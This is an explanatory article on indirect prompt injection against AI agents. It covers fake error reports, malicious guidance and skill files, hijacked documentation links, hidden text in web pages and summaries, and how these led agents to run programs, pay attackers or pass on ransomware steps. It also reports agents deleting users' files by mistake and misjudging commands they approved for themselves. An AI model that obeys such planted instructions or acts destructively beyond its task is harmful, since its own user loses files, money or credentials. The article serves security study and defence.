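# Ransomware and other harm from hidden instructions to AI agents, and why human approval may not stop it

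## How can text that an agent reads harm the agent's own user?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, browse the web, run commands or send messages for a user. People use agents to repair software, sort email and file expense claims. For almost any such job, the agent has to read agent-facing content, which is material that its user did not write and may never look at, such as web pages, error reports, documentation and the guidance that comes with a plug-in. Anyone who can write some of this content can try to steer the agent. Because the agent works with its user's files and accounts, the user is usually the one harmed when an attempt succeeds.

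An attacker can plant instructions in content an agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Attackers can use it to install ransomware, which is malicious software that makes a victim's files unusable, usually by encrypting them, so that the attacker can demand payment.

### What the model reads

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates this with a business trip. The user asks the agent to submit some receipts. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the claim. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, so the agent asks whether it may fetch the company's expense policy, reads it, and changes its plan to fit.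 The agent was right to change its behaviour in response to a document that the user did not write. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from acting on what it finds along the way, so making it ignore everything except the user is not a solution to harmful text.

An agent acts through tool calls, each a request to run a command, open a page or use some other tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and ordinary software performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Liu (2026), in the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes how the harness assembles the prompt, extracts the tool calls from the model's output, applies the permission policy, carries out the action, appends the result to the record, and repeats the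 cycle.

This appending causes the trouble. After ten turns, the model's input contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output, and every page, file and error message that the tools have returned. The user's one-sentence request may be a very small part of it. Liu cites a ratio from Manus, a company that runs a general-purpose agent, of roughly 100 input tokens (fragments of words) for each output token. The ratio is this high because the harness feeds the whole growing record back into the model at every step.

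Anthropic's interface puts tool results in a message under the user's role, inside a block that identifies them as tool results. The block shows where the text came from, but not how much authority it should have. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) notes that harnesses typically put tool outputs back into the context without explicitly marking how much to trust them.

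Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database instructions into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers now prevent this by fixing the structure of the query in advance, so that the database treats whatever a visitor types as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't be repaired this way, because a model has no separate channel for instructions and only predicts the next token in a single sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user, and they can mark outside text as data. He regards both as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, and expects them to make attacks rarer without ending them.

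### Who first described the attack

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from someone else. An attacker could leave text where a search would retrieve it, or send it to the victim, for instance in an email that an assistant would process. The researchers demonstrated such attacks against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They classified the threats by the harm done: theft of information, fraud, intrusion into systems, the spread of malware, manipulated content and loss of service.

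These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible on the systems of early 2023, but did not measure how often they succeed. Greshake and colleagues also made a more lasting conceptual claim, that once a model retrieves outside text and can act on it, processing that text is analogous to running a stranger's program. They also wrote that this kind of attack takes less technical skill than most attacks on machine-learning systems, and that an attacker might only need to state a goal and let the model work out the steps.

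According to Chu, an agent is supposed to give most weight to its developer, then to the operator who deploys it, then to the user, and least to the environment, meaning whatever its tools bring back. In practice, most agents treat the environment as highly trustworthy. Chu calls this failure "principal trust inversion" and, in a review of 116 papers, finds it behind every attack on the tool layer. A single author coded the papers, which makes "every" a little less certain. Chu describes a ranking that agents fail to enforce, while David C doubts that a model has any means of enforcing it. These views need not conflict, since the software around a model can enforce rules that the model cannot, but the difference affects where to look for a remedy.

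### Borrowed authority

Hidden instructions can harm the user because the agent acts with the user's access rights. They would matter little if the agent could only talk. Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing its access rights.

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers let the compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, write files in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. He had no permission to overwrite it, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of his, so the compiler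 overwrote the file and the billing information was lost.

Hardy focuses on how hard it is to say what went wrong. The operating system applied its rules, and the compiler's code was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. The compiler, in his phrase, "serves two masters", carrying some authority from each, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. His remedy was to combine the name of a thing with the right to use it. Whoever names the output file must also hand over permission to write to it, which a user without that permission cannot do.

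An agent is a deputy in the same sense. It holds the user's authority to read files, run programs and send messages, and it takes direction from text of mixed origin. If a stranger's web page leads it to make a harmful tool call, the call goes out under the user's name, so it passes a check on whether that user may run the program. The agent's position is in one respect worse than the compiler's, because Hardy's culprit was a customer with an account on the machine, whereas a stranger can publish a web page without one. Engineers could also, with effort, separate the two authorities that the compiler mixed up. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because the confusion arises in the reading of the text itself. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much harm through the agent as with direct access to its tools.

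### From planted text to encrypted files

Ransomware fits this pattern well. NTIA's *Ransomware*, a page from the US telecommunications agency, describes software that encrypts the files on a device, making them and any systems that rely on them unusable. The attackers then demand a ransom for decryption. A program needs permission to change a file before it can encrypt it. The user has that permission for all of their own work, and so does an agent running under the user's account.

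The attacker writes the ransomware in advance, so the agent only has to download and run it. Coding agents routinely download and run programs when they install libraries or run tests. Training a model to refuse requests for malicious code is therefore of limited help, because the attacker doesn't ask it to write any.

Take a developer who asks an agent to find out why a program has stopped working. The attack on this developer has five stages.

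1. Planted text. An attacker has put instructions into material that an agent on this sort of job might consult. The attacker has never heard of the developer and has no access to the developer's computer.
2. The agent's reading. While looking for the fault, the agent opens that material, and the harness adds it to the record alongside the developer's request. The developer may see no more than a note that the agent consulted a source.
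3. A proposed action. The model takes the planted instructions for part of the repair and emits a tool call to fetch a program and start it. The computer is still unharmed, because a tool call is only a request.
4. The approval prompt. The harness compares the request with the user's settings. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. An allow-rule is a setting that lets a class of actions run without one, and if an allow-rule covers this action, the stage drops out.
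5. The damage. The program runs with the developer's rights and encrypts what it can reach.

How much the agent can reach depends on how somebody set it up, usually well before the attack. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the possible damage depends on what an agent can do, and that a warning in its prompt removes none of those abilities. Her example is a database incident in which the working data and the recovery data were both within reach. Backups that the agent can reach would not save the developer here either.

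The attacker acts only at the start. Legitimate components then carry out the attack by doing their usual jobs, such as searching, calling tools, checking permissions and starting programs. Chu regards this as typical of attacks on agents, in which authorised actions combine to cause harm, even if none of them looks wrong by itself. The stages can also be weeks apart, because some agents keep a long-term memory, and text that enters it can affect an unrelated task later.

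The attacker must succeed at every stage to cause the damage, so its probability is the product of four chances: that the agent meets the planted text, that it then proposes the harmful action, that the action gets past approval, and that the program does its work. If, to use invented numbers, an agent proposes the harmful action in one encounter out of ten and users approve half of those proposals, the program runs in one encounter out of twenty. But measuring these two rates separately and multiplying them would be a mistake, because they are related. The user often judges the action by the agent's explanation of it, which comes from the same model that has just read the attacker's text. Greshake and colleagues recognized this problem early, describing the model as an easily manipulated layer between people and their information, on which people may still rely too much.

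### Criminal use and honest error

News reports use similar words for two other kinds of event.

Criminals can knowingly use an agent to attack somebody else. The Ukrainian news report *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) describes a case that the cloud-security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. An agent broke into a server, stole credentials, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote its own ransom note. Early coverage described the attack as having no human oversight, but Sysdig's Michael Clark then clarified that a person had set up the operation, supplied its infrastructure and chosen the victim. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a mixed case that the security company Bitdefender investigated, in which a human operator and an agent each carried out part of a ransomware attack.

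In the JadePuffer case, the agent did what its operator wanted, and nobody had deceived it. The victim was a third party who never saw an approval prompt, so had no chance to refuse. The agent got in through a known software flaw, which the victim could have patched. Such cases are evidence that agents can carry out the technical work of extortion, but they reveal very little about whether a stranger's text can make an agent harm its own user. Chu's survey excludes criminal use, as the subject of a separate literature.

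The other kind of event involves no attacker. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a technical error with junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar accident, in which an agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

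An accident by the agent may leave the owner of the files with much the same result as an attack, and limiting what the agent can reach helps in both cases. But an attacker chooses the target, can show the same text to many agents, and can rewrite it after a failure, so a good record on accidents is weak evidence of safety against planted instructions. Anthropic also treats misreading the user's intent and prompt injection as separate risks, and expects both to intensify as agents take on more consequential work.

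The distinction between planted instructions and other text is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues mention incidents in which retrieved text triggered hostile replies from a model, although nobody had intended it to. The text steered the model just as a planted instruction would.

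## Why would an agent mistake a malicious instruction for a repair step?

A developer who asks an agent to fix an error usually doesn't know what the repair will involve, so the agent has to find out by reading the error report, the manual of the component that failed, or the notes that came with the project. Much of this material is instructions. An installation guide is mostly a list of commands, and error messages often end with advice on what to change. An agent that refused to act on any of it would seldom repair anything. Because the user's request already sends the agent looking for instructions that somebody else wrote, an attacker can supply a malicious one without having to talk the agent into anything unusual.

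People handle the same problem by using cues about who wrote something. A developer may recognise a colleague's name, or know from experience that a certain forum is unreliable, but a model has far fewer such cues. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli, who heads work on AI provenance at Polygraf AI, calls this a failure of attribution.

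The harness's label on a tool result helps little, because it identifies only the channel, and many people may be able to write to that channel. For example, a report from an error-tracking service can contain text from anyone who can send reports to that service. Each new connection increases the number of people whose text can reach the agent. This is one reason the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents to become more exposed as they draw on more outside tools and data (*FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, 2026).

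### Advice that seems to finish the job

Some planted instructions are unrelated to the user's task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Writing a summary doesn't require sending passwords, and a model, a filter or an attentive user could reject the instruction for that reason alone.

That question doesn't help against a false repair. If the user wants a broken program to work and an error report recommends installing a missing component, a competent engineer would consider installing it. The action is relevant to the request and needs no unusual access, and an agent that refused might seem to have failed at its task. The danger depends on who gave the advice and what the component contains, and the agent can't tell either from the wording of the advice. Making a model better at following documentation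 would not obviously make it safer here, and might make it less safe.

The security company Guardio drew this distinction in 2025, in a test it called PromptFix. The name refers to ClickFix, an older trick in which a fake error or verification message persuades a person to run a harmful script. Infosecurity Magazine's *“PromptFix” Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* describes how Guardio's researchers posed as a scammer and sent a message, apparently from the user's doctor, with a link to blood test results. The agent followed the link to a fake version of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Text invisible to people described the puzzle as one the agent could solve for its user. The agent clicked, which downloaded a file that Guardio had made harmless.

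Guardio's researchers said they had misled the model by appealing to its purpose of helping its user quickly and completely, rather than trying to "glitch the model into obedience". Their report, *Scamlexity*, also describes two tests with ordinary scams aimed at people. The AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser bought an item from a fake shop and followed a link to a real phishing site. These demonstrations used 2025 products, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would fail today. But they showed early on that an attacker could deceive an agent about the situation without changing its goal of serving the user.

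### Tenet Security's false error reports

In June 2026 Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an attack on coding agents that it named agentjacking. The attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software so that developers can see what has failed. Sentry accepts reports from outside by design, because the software that sends them often runs on other people's devices. Tenet sent it false reports containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with the unresolved errors, the agent retrieved a false report, mistook the advice for a repair step, and downloaded and ran a program that Tenet had published.

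The program was harmless and only confirmed that an agent had run it. But it ran with the developer's full rights, which are all that ransomware would need. Tenet warns that a malicious program in its place could have stolen passwords, access keys and private code.

Tenet has a product to sell, and its figures measure different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that this was the rate in controlled tests. Neither article gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent, so readers can't tell how much chance might have affected the total or whether one of the three resisted better than the others.

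Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the false advice "in controlled testing", and that Tenet confirmed executions at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* instead reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the test program. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* repeats Hackread's count, so it doesn't independently confirm it. In both versions, the agents were separate running copies of a few products. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* blurs this, and also says that agents would "always" carry out the malicious instructions, which contradicts an 85% success rate.

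Tenet counted 2,388 organisations as exposed, meaning that an outsider could have sent false reports to their Sentry projects. An exposed organisation would come to harm only if one of its developers had connected an agent to Sentry and asked it to look into errors while a false report was waiting. The agent would then have to follow the advice in the report, and a person or an allow-rule would have to let the program run. The 4% obtained by dividing 100 by 2,388 is not a success rate, because the 2,388 came from a search for openings rather than a series of attempts. According to CPO Magazine, it is unclear whether any criminal has used the technique.

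The mechanism is better supported than the rates, because Sentry acknowledged the problem. The agents also ran the program even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data, which seems more informative than any of the percentages. Such a warning probably only works if the agent recognises the data as untrusted. Here, the developer had asked the agent to consult Sentry, the developer's own monitoring service, and nothing about the report suggested that the warning applied to it.

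Tenet blames "implicit trust", arguing that a developer could check whether an error came from a real crash but an agent cannot. This probably overstates the difference, since a coding agent can often examine the code and try to reproduce the error, and a developer in a hurry may well follow Sentry's advice without checking it. Tenet's tests do show that the agents usually ran the suggested program without establishing that there was anything to repair.

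Conventional security software did not catch the attack either, because it looks for unauthorised behaviour and every step here was authorised. Tenet concludes that the attack can be caught only in the agent while it runs. Tenet has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its own products work there, but its reasoning may still be correct.

### What Sentry declined to change

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and did not fix the underlying cause. It did add a filter against one piece of text that Tenet had used in its demonstration. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry thinks the defence belongs in middleware, the software between the service and the agent.

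Sentry's refusal is easier to defend than it sounds, because an error report has to contain whatever the failing program produced. That may be almost any text, so the service can't restrict reports to approved phrases. It also can't easily tell an invented crash from a real one. But Tenet also complains that Sentry's connection for agents returns this outside material as if it were trusted output from Sentry itself. Sentry could presumably do more to keep the two apart, though by David C's argument clearer marking would only make the attack rarer.

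The Next Web argues that the flaw extends beyond Sentry, because support tickets, documentation and other outside data carry the same risk. Tenet's next disclosure supports this. In August, the company showed that agents also wrongly trust records from two other widely used services, Cloudflare and Datadog (Coker, 2026, *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*). With Cloudflare's recommended settings, the attack succeeded against Claude Code nine times out of ten. In one demonstration, a second AI system adopted the false advice as its own conclusion, and the coding agent trusted it for that reason. Text can thus gain credibility as it passes between systems, even though nobody has checked it.

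Coker also repeats Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The claim seems to rest on market share, since Datadog runs in 48% of those companies and Cloudflare in 42%. A company can use either service without letting an agent read the service's records and act on them, so the figure has the same weakness as the 2,388.

### Files that agents follow by design

In Tenet's tests, agents treated data as instructions, whereas guidance files are meant to instruct agents. When a coding agent starts work in a folder, it looks for a file, often named AGENTS.md, that explains how to work there. Developers use these files to record which tools a project needs or which tests to run, and the agent follows them as part of its assignment.

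In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious file of this kind on a customer's computer. It was in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how it had got there. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes it as a 13-kilobyte file resembling ordinary engineering guidelines. A step near the end appeared to set up tools before the user's task but would have installed known malware. Forever Security's monitoring stopped the installation before any code ran.

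Unlike the text in Tenet's and Guardio's tests, this file seems to have come from a real attacker, although the attempt failed. When Forever Security gave the file to Codex on an isolated machine, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of tests. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. The company reports that about half of its customers run coding agents in the downloads folder, though this may not be true of other users. The German site KIberblick cautions in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, that its post is partly an advertisement, and that no one has independently checked the numbers.

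The agent trusted this file because of its name and location. That makes sense in a project folder, where the developer has usually chosen the contents or at least looked them over. But the agent applied the same convention to a downloads folder, which collects material from all over the web. Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since their agents did what their makers intended. That may be too generous, because a company could keep guidance files but have its agent treat those in a downloads folder with more suspicion than those in a project.

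Websites have begun to publish something similar for visiting agents, in a file called llms.txt. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, describes it as a small, curated map of a site, which saves a language model from reading the full pages. On software product websites, the file often includes installation steps.

In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these guidance files, and on 120 of the sites a file pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a computer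 at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the start-up as Pandex and gives the total as 8,565 files, with 237 faulty references. One of the two file totals is presumably a slip. The other numbers can both be right, because one site may have several faulty references. The article also reports that the first response came after four minutes, and that the researchers found one case where someone had already used such a gap to distribute real malware.

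The companies wrote the text in these 120 sites' files themselves and in good faith. Because nobody had planted an instruction, the experiment falls outside the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, explains in a passage that a reader quotes beneath Schneier's post that the danger comes later, when a package or address lapses and someone else claims it. Even an agent that could verify perfectly who had written an instruction would have followed these, because the author was genuine. It would also have needed to check who currently owned the package or address the instruction pointed to. Hertz says that agents treat a vendor's documentation as "ground truth", and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

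How much this matters depends on how many agents read such files, and the evidence is patchy. Common Crawl cites one estimate that fewer than 0.005% of all websites have an llms.txt file, and another that 28% of a sample of 137,210 domains do. It also cites a two-month study of a single website's logs, which recorded no visits from four well-known AI crawlers. But crawlers mostly gather text in bulk, whereas a coding agent may open the file looking for installation steps. In *What is actually inside llms.txt*, Common Crawl reports that 2.54% of the files it examined came from parked domains (registered names without a real website) that advertised themselves to agents. A small share of the files contained instructions for the model reading them.

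### When the job is to look for danger

An agent may follow a malicious instruction even when its task gives it reason to suspect the material. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published a test of this called "Friendly Fire". Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had agents inspect an outside code library for security problems, a job AI companies advertise their agents for. Text in the library presented a harmful program as part of the library's normal security checks, and the agents ran the program on the user's machine.

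The Hacker News (2026) reports that the set-ups were standard installations of Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and of OpenAI's Codex. Infosecurity Magazine identifies the Codex model as GPT-5.5. All ran in a mode where the agent approves its own commands unless it judges them risky, and the agents misjudged this command. The false step suited the request well because running a checking tool looks like part of a thorough review.

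*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had already pointed out that AI security tools have to process untrusted replies from the systems they examine, while having the power to run commands and change settings. Friendly Fire adds that knowing the material is untrusted is not enough. The user had asked the agent to judge the library, and the agent took its instructions for doing so from the library's own documentation.

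Mahammadli reports that more advanced models sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the planted material and ran the program anyway. If so, better detection would solve only part of the problem, because these models had some evidence of a trap and still did what the task seemed to require.

Milanov and Khlaaf believe that nobody can fix this in the model itself, and the AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use such agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It also considers human oversight insufficient. Tenet, by contrast, recommends that a person approve every command. Mahammadli agrees with the AI Now researchers about the cause but rejects their conclusion. He attributes the danger to a common but flawed design in which one process can read untrusted data, run commands and access a sensitive environment, while only a safety classifier protects the user.

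Their disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can still do useful work when those abilities are separated. For code review, Mahammadli seems to have the better case. An agent that could read the library but not run programs on the user's machine might still have been fooled into writing a bad report, though it could not have run the attacker's code there. A repair agent is harder to restrict this way because much of its work is installing and running software.

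### Text in plain sight

PromptFix relied on text that a person could not see, but most of the later attacks used visible text. The file that Forever Security found was plain text in one of the most familiar folders on the computer. Any developer can open an error report in Sentry, and anyone with a browser can read a company's llms.txt file. These attacks needed only that the agent read the text and the user did not, which is normal when someone hands over a job to avoid doing the reading. A program that searched only for invisible text would have missed all of them.

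Opening the report might not have helped the developer much either. Tenet describes its false advice as visually indistinguishable from Sentry's own, so the developer would have found a plausible error followed by a plausible remedy. Without opening it, the developer would have had only the agent's account, in which the attacker's instruction may appear as the agent's own suggested repair.

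## Has ransomware been delivered this way?

Researchers have delivered ransomware through an agent in a test environment. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a criminal has done the same to a real victim by deceiving the victim's own agent. But criminals have used agent add-ons to steal passwords, and have planted text meant to make agents pay them.

Reports often call all of these events "attacks" or "incidents", but they are very different kinds of evidence. A laboratory demonstration shows that an attack can work on the researchers' own systems. A scan finds exposure, meaning openings that an attacker could use, as at the 2,388 organisations that Tenet counted. In an attempt in real use, someone other than a researcher has planted harmful material where other people's agents might encounter it, as with the file Forever Security found in a customer's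 downloads folder. A confirmed loss requires a victim who lost files, money or secrets.

| Grade of evidence | Ransomware | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | An altered skill encrypted files in a test environment; AI summaries passed on ransomware-style steps with a harmless command | False error reports led coding agents to run a stranger's program |
| Exposure found by scanning | The same openings could carry ransomware | Thousands of published skills rely on outside instructions that could change |
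| Attempt seen in real use | None publicly known; instructions to delete files come closest | Payment traps, phishing emails, malicious skills |
| Confirmed loss | None publicly known | Reported theft of passwords and keys through skills, with no reliable count of victims |

### The MedusaLocker demonstration

A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that teaches an agent a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. In December 2025 the security company Cato Networks published the first publicly documented execution of ransomware through a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

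In *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, Cherny (2025) describes slightly altering a skill that Anthropic had published for making animated images. Her version also downloaded and ran MedusaLocker, which is real ransomware, and it encrypted the files in Cato's test environment. The skill still made images as usual.

The user in this scenario had approved running the skill. In Claude's strictest mode, the user also reviews any new code that Claude writes, but the user did not see the code that did the damage. After the first approval, there were no further prompts, log entries or warnings.

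Claude could not inspect the ransomware either. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* reports that Claude reviewed the skill's visible code before running it, but could not see what the skill downloaded later. Cherny, who ran the test, gives an account that fits this one. Li and colleagues' account differs slightly. They say the code bundled with a skill never enters the model's context, so Claude had no basis for judging it. In both versions, Claude never read the harmful program. A more capable model might have become suspicious of the download, but it could not have recognised the ransomware by reading the package more carefully.

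Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. The company replied that skills are meant to execute code. It said Claude asks users before running a skill and warns them that it may use the skill's instructions, code or files. It added that "it is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills". Anthropic later gave Axios the same response.

Installing any software means trusting whoever supplied it, so Anthropic has a point. But its advice only helps people who can tell which skills deserve trust, and that is hard to tell with a slightly altered copy of Anthropic's own skill. Cherny objects that a single approval lets a skill read and write files, download more programs and open network connections without asking again, though she doesn't dispute that skills need to run code.

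Her test involved no unsuspecting users, so it doesn't show how many people would install such a skill. She also doesn't report the number of attempts. Her warning that one installation could cause a multimillion-dollar incident relies on an IBM estimate that ransomware incidents cost $5.08 million on average, whatever their cause.

The attack also differs from the false repairs in Tenet's tests, where text alone led the agent to a harmful program. Here the user installs a package with a hidden function, an old technique known as a Trojan horse. The agent mainly gives the user a reason to install the package and some reassurance, because the user may assume that Claude's review covered everything that would run.

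### What one approval covers

Li and colleagues describe the problem using two sets of actions. *A* contains every action an agent can take, and *D* contains the actions that a skill's description declares. Users believe they are granting roughly *D*, but installing the skill grants all of *A*. In later sessions, the skill can use any action in *A* that is not in *D*, written *A* \ *D*, without asking. For an image-making skill, *D* might include reading and saving pictures, while encrypting the user's documents would be in *A* \ *D*. A believable description therefore affects whether people install a skill, but doesn't limit what the skill can do afterwards.

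The consent also covers the skill in general rather than a particular version of its contents, so it still applies if the author changes the skill later, and no mechanism notifies the people who approved it. Authors may declare which tools a skill is allowed to use, but the standard doesn't require agents to enforce the declaration. Claude Code applies it when deciding whether to permit an action, but Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents doesn't read it.

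ChatGPT plugins, an earlier design that OpenAI introduced in 2023, were much more restricted than skills. They ran on their suppliers' servers and could perform only the operations they had listed, and OpenAI reviewed each one before publication. But writing a plugin required knowing how to program, few developers or users adopted the system, and OpenAI closed it in April 2024. Anyone who can write plain instructions can write a skill, which helps explain why the format is popular and why it is hard to state in advance what a given skill will do.

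In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed flaws that let a malicious project act in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust it. These were errors in one product, and updates fixed them. In Cherny's test, the prompt appeared as intended and the user answered it, so there was no comparable error to fix, which helps explain Anthropic's response to Cherny. Li and colleagues think that closing the gap would require changing the standard itself, for example by asking for consent to each kind of action.

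The damage a skill can do depends on where it runs. Skills run in isolation on Anthropic's API but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code. Claude Code has added optional isolation modes since skills first appeared.

### Ransomware steps in an AI summary

An AI tool that cannot run programs may still help to deliver ransomware. In August 2025 CloudSEK, a security company based in Singapore, tested tools that summarise web pages. Its researchers made a page with harmless visible text on a medical subject and instructions hidden from human readers. The summary advised the reader to run a command on their own computer, supposedly to fix a problem. This adapts ClickFix, a trick that gives such advice in fake error messages, by putting the advice in a summary the person already trusts. The command in the test was harmless and stood in for one that would start ransomware.

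Most of the summaries contained only the planted steps. Others also included a condensed version of the visible text, and an attentive reader might have wondered why an article about the nervous system included computer repairs. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* also notes that the technique did not always work as intended. CloudSEK names one commercial product, Sider.ai, and reports the same result with a summariser it built itself. It does not say how many attempts it made, and it acknowledges that other models might behave differently and that a tool that cleaned the page first might not pass on the steps.

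In this attack the reader, rather than the agent, carries out the steps. The summariser makes no tool call, so no approval prompt appears. CloudSEK argues that people are more likely to follow instructions from an assistant than from a stranger. That seems plausible, but the test measured only what the summarisers wrote and had no human participants.

CloudSEK also predicted that criminals could adopt the method within weeks. More than a year later, the closest public example seems to be a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes emails written for both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The emails looked like internal correspondence and carried an attachment that would lead to stolen passwords or malware. If the recipient overlooked the email, planted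 instructions could make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent.

Here too, the person has to open the attachment, and the AI's role is to make that more likely. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article reports no victims. The campaign is therefore good evidence that criminals have begun writing for AI assistants as well as for people, but it doesn't show that they profit from it.

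### Payment traps on the web

Criminals have also tried to make agents spend their users' money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises two campaigns on live websites, reported by the security company Zscaler in July 2026. One site imitated a programming library's documentation. Its planted text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Tenet's tests used similar false fixes, but with a program instead of a purchase. The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its planted text urged agents to treat the site as genuine.

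Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites, running it with each of 26 language models. Four of the models made the fraudulent payment. In the DeBank test, two models classified the fake site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one. The websites are real-world attempts, but these payments took place in Zscaler's isolated test environment, and the article identifies no real user who lost money.

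OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, nonetheless describes the two campaigns as "resulting in financial losses". The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated, so anyone counting confirmed losses from such databases would need to check each entry against the original report.

Earlier searches had found similar traps. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes payment instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on public websites in 2026, including one with every detail of a PayPal transaction filled in. Another planted text appeared to be a test of which AI systems would respond. Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but it saw the same templates on several domains and inferred that somebody was producing them with organised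 tools.

Legitimate businesses sometimes plant instructions too. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its official command-line tool had returned error messages telling agents to hand over details of the user's computer and their own operating instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. An agent that trusted every message from its user's cloud provider would have had no reason to refuse, but nothing public shows that any agent complied, and the developer who discovered the messages supplied none of the information.

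### Instructions to destroy files

Text instructing an agent to delete files would cause much of the same damage as ransomware, and two real-world examples are public.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl's archive, which adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of such instructions, had the company's Gemini model classify the results, and then checked them by hand. Most of what they found was harmless, such as jokes or attempts to have AI assistants recommend the website owner's business. But a number of sites carried instructions to delete all the files on the computer of anyone whose assistant read them.

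Google judged these instructions unlikely to succeed and thought most came from individuals trying experiments or pranks. It also found that malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the underlying counts, so it's hard to tell whether this is a large increase in a small number or something more serious.

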